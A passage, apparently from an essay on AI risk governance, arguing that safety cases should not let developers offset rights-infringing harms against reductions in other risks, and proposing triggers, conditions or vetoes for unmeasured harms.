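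Existing ways of combining risks could make the omission worse. Under the principle Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent", an organisation may accept one risk if it has reduced others by at least as much. A developer could use this principle to offset the elders' loss with a better filter against insults. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Harms that infringe a right should make at least the feature that causes them unacceptable, because the people who lose the right are often not the people who benefit from the reduction in other risks.

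The separation is therefore sound for measurable harms, but it needs an addition for the rest. The safety case should list each reported harm that has no measure and attach a trigger, a condition or a veto to it, depending on the standing of the people who reported it. The numerical limit would keep its meaning, but staying within it could not make up for an unmet condition. This would make safety cases longer and some releases slower. It would also give the developer an incentive to find that the people reporting a harm have no standing, so someone else should decide their standing.
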